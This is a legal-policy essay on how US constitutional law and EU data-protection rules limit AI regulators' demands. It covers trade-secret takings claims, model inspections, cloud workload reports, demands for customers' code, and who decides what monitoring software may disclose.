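The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay compensation if it takes private property for public use. In a 1984 case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property. In *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, Musser (2026) expects AI companies to claim often that regulations take their trade secrets, because copyright and patents rarely cover model weights. Elon Musk's company xAI has already made such a claim in a lawsuit to block a California law that requires developers to publish general information about their training data. In March 2026, a judge refused to suspend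 the law, finding that xAI had not shown that the required disclosures threatened any secret. xAI appealed.

Requiring companies to report confidentially to a regulator is much safer from this kind of challenge than requiring publication, because publishing a trade secret ends its secrecy. Musser suggests that laws should state clearly when officials may publish what they receive, and offer arbitration to companies that want compensation. A law that didn't promise confidentiality might be easier to defend in court, but it would give companies more reason to withhold information.

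### When the European Commission inspects a model

In Europe, the main legal question is usually whether officials need each piece of information, rather than whether they have a warrant. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a developer needs a lawful basis to hand over personal data. A binding request under Article 91 of the AI Act should provide one, because the developer would be legally required to comply. A parallel 2018 regulation lets the European Commission use personal data it needs for its public tasks.

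Both regulations require data minimisation, which means using only the personal data needed for the purpose. Officials who test a model through an API can write their own prompts, so they don't need customers' conversations. After a serious incident, they might need the conversations that led to it, but not a month of every customer's conversations.

The EU's data protection authorities concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. Copying such a model's weights to a government server could therefore count as processing personal data, which is another reason to test the model on the developer's own machines.

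Developers can't refuse a valid request just because the answer contains a trade secret. Article 78 of the AI Act requires officials to protect secrets, including source code, to ask only for data that is strictly necessary, and to delete that data when they no longer need it. EU officials also have a duty of professional secrecy that continues after they leave their jobs. These duties can deter misuse, but they offer less protection against a foreign intelligence service that breaks into the Commission's computers.

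Bulk collection would be harder to defend. Since 2014, the EU's Court of Justice has repeatedly rejected laws that made telephone and internet companies keep records of everyone's communications, although it allows temporary exceptions for serious threats to national security. A law requiring AI providers to keep all prompts for the authorities would probably meet the same objection.

### A list of sites that hold a designated model

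If Congress required developers to give a regulator a confidential list of every site where they store a designated model, that demand would be the easiest to defend. It would be definite and relevant, as the test in *California Bankers* requires, and developers already know where they store their models. The list would be factual, reveal nothing about users and remain secret if the regulator protected it. Publishing it would help thieves and saboteurs and weaken the government's case.

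The developer would still need a way to object before any penalty. It might argue, for example, that the government was wrong to designate its model, which would be hard if the criteria were classified. To visit the sites, inspectors would need a warrant, the company's consent or a procedure that satisfies *Patel*. In Europe, the list would contain hardly any personal data, and Article 78 would protect the rest.

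### Monthly workload summaries from cloud companies

A monthly summary that gives each large customer's name, number of chips, hours of use and data centre would probably survive a Fourth Amendment challenge, because it resembles the currency reports that the Supreme Court upheld. But Congress should require these summaries by statute, because an agency that relied on its general powers could violate the Stored Communications Act's limits on giving customer records to the government. A high reporting threshold would also help by excluding small customers, whose records are of little use.

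Reports on cloud customers' computing become harder to defend legally as they include more detail about the workloads themselves. If a cloud company had to open encrypted workloads to distinguish training from inference, customers could claim an unreasonable search and the company could claim compelled speech. Lu acknowledges that the reports least open to legal challenge may also be the least useful.

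### Source code from every API customer

A demand for every API customer's source code would be the least likely to survive a court challenge. The code is on the customer's own machines, so the government could not argue that the customer had already given it to a third party. Most customers are not suspected of anything. A court would probably find the demand too broad, even if the regulator called it a reporting duty instead of a search.

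Giving everyone a chance to object would also be slow. If 100,000 firms had to hand over their code and 1 per cent asked for a hearing, the government would have to arrange 1,000 hearings. Each firm could argue that its code was a trade secret, and some could claim it was protected speech. In Europe, officials would struggle to show they needed the code behind a bakery's AI customer service agent, for example, to assess the risks of a model.

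Limiting the demand to hacking scaffolds would answer some of these objections but raise another, because the Fifth Amendment also protects individuals from having to incriminate themselves. In *Haynes v. United States* (1968), the Supreme Court overturned a man's conviction for possessing an unregistered sawn-off shotgun, because registering it would have meant admitting a crime. An individual with an illegal hacking tool might use the same defence. Companies do not have this right, and the defence is weaker against a duty that applies to the general public.

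A court would be much more likely to uphold a subpoena for one customer's code after an incident than routine monitoring. The customer could challenge the subpoena, and officials could explain why they wanted that particular program.

### Who decides what a monitoring system may disclose

Some supporters of monitoring think better technology can avoid most of these conflicts. Gloria Z suggests that verification may not require giving up privacy. Trusted execution environments or network taps could keep customers' data inside a data centre and release only an approved result, such as "no violation found". This would protect privacy much better than sending the logs to a government office.

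Somebody has to write the program that decides what to release. With a small change to its list of search terms, a program that searched for requests about nerve agents could search for the names of journalists. Attestation would not prevent this if the people in charge had approved the change.

Short answers can also reveal a great deal if officials choose the questions. Suppose a system with a million accounts answers only yes or no, and an official wants to know who entered a certain prompt. The official could ask whether the account is in the first half of the list, then in the first half of what remains, and so on. Twenty answers would be enough to find it:

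2²⁰ = 1,048,576

The law would need to specify what the monitoring software may check as well as what form its results take. A legislature could list the permitted checks in a published statute and require an independent body, such as a court or data protection authority, to approve any change. The monitored machines could be set to reject new monitoring software unless both the regulator and that body had signed it. Outsiders could check the software if its code were public, although publishing the details of a misuse filter would help people evade it.

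Not collecting the data gives stronger protection. In July 2025 Google moved its users' location histories from its own servers to their devices, and it says it can no longer answer warrants for all the phones near a crime scene. To get that ability back, the government would have to make Google redesign its service, and the Apple case left open whether the government can force a company to write software for it. If a monitoring system were already in place, officials would only need approval for a new list.
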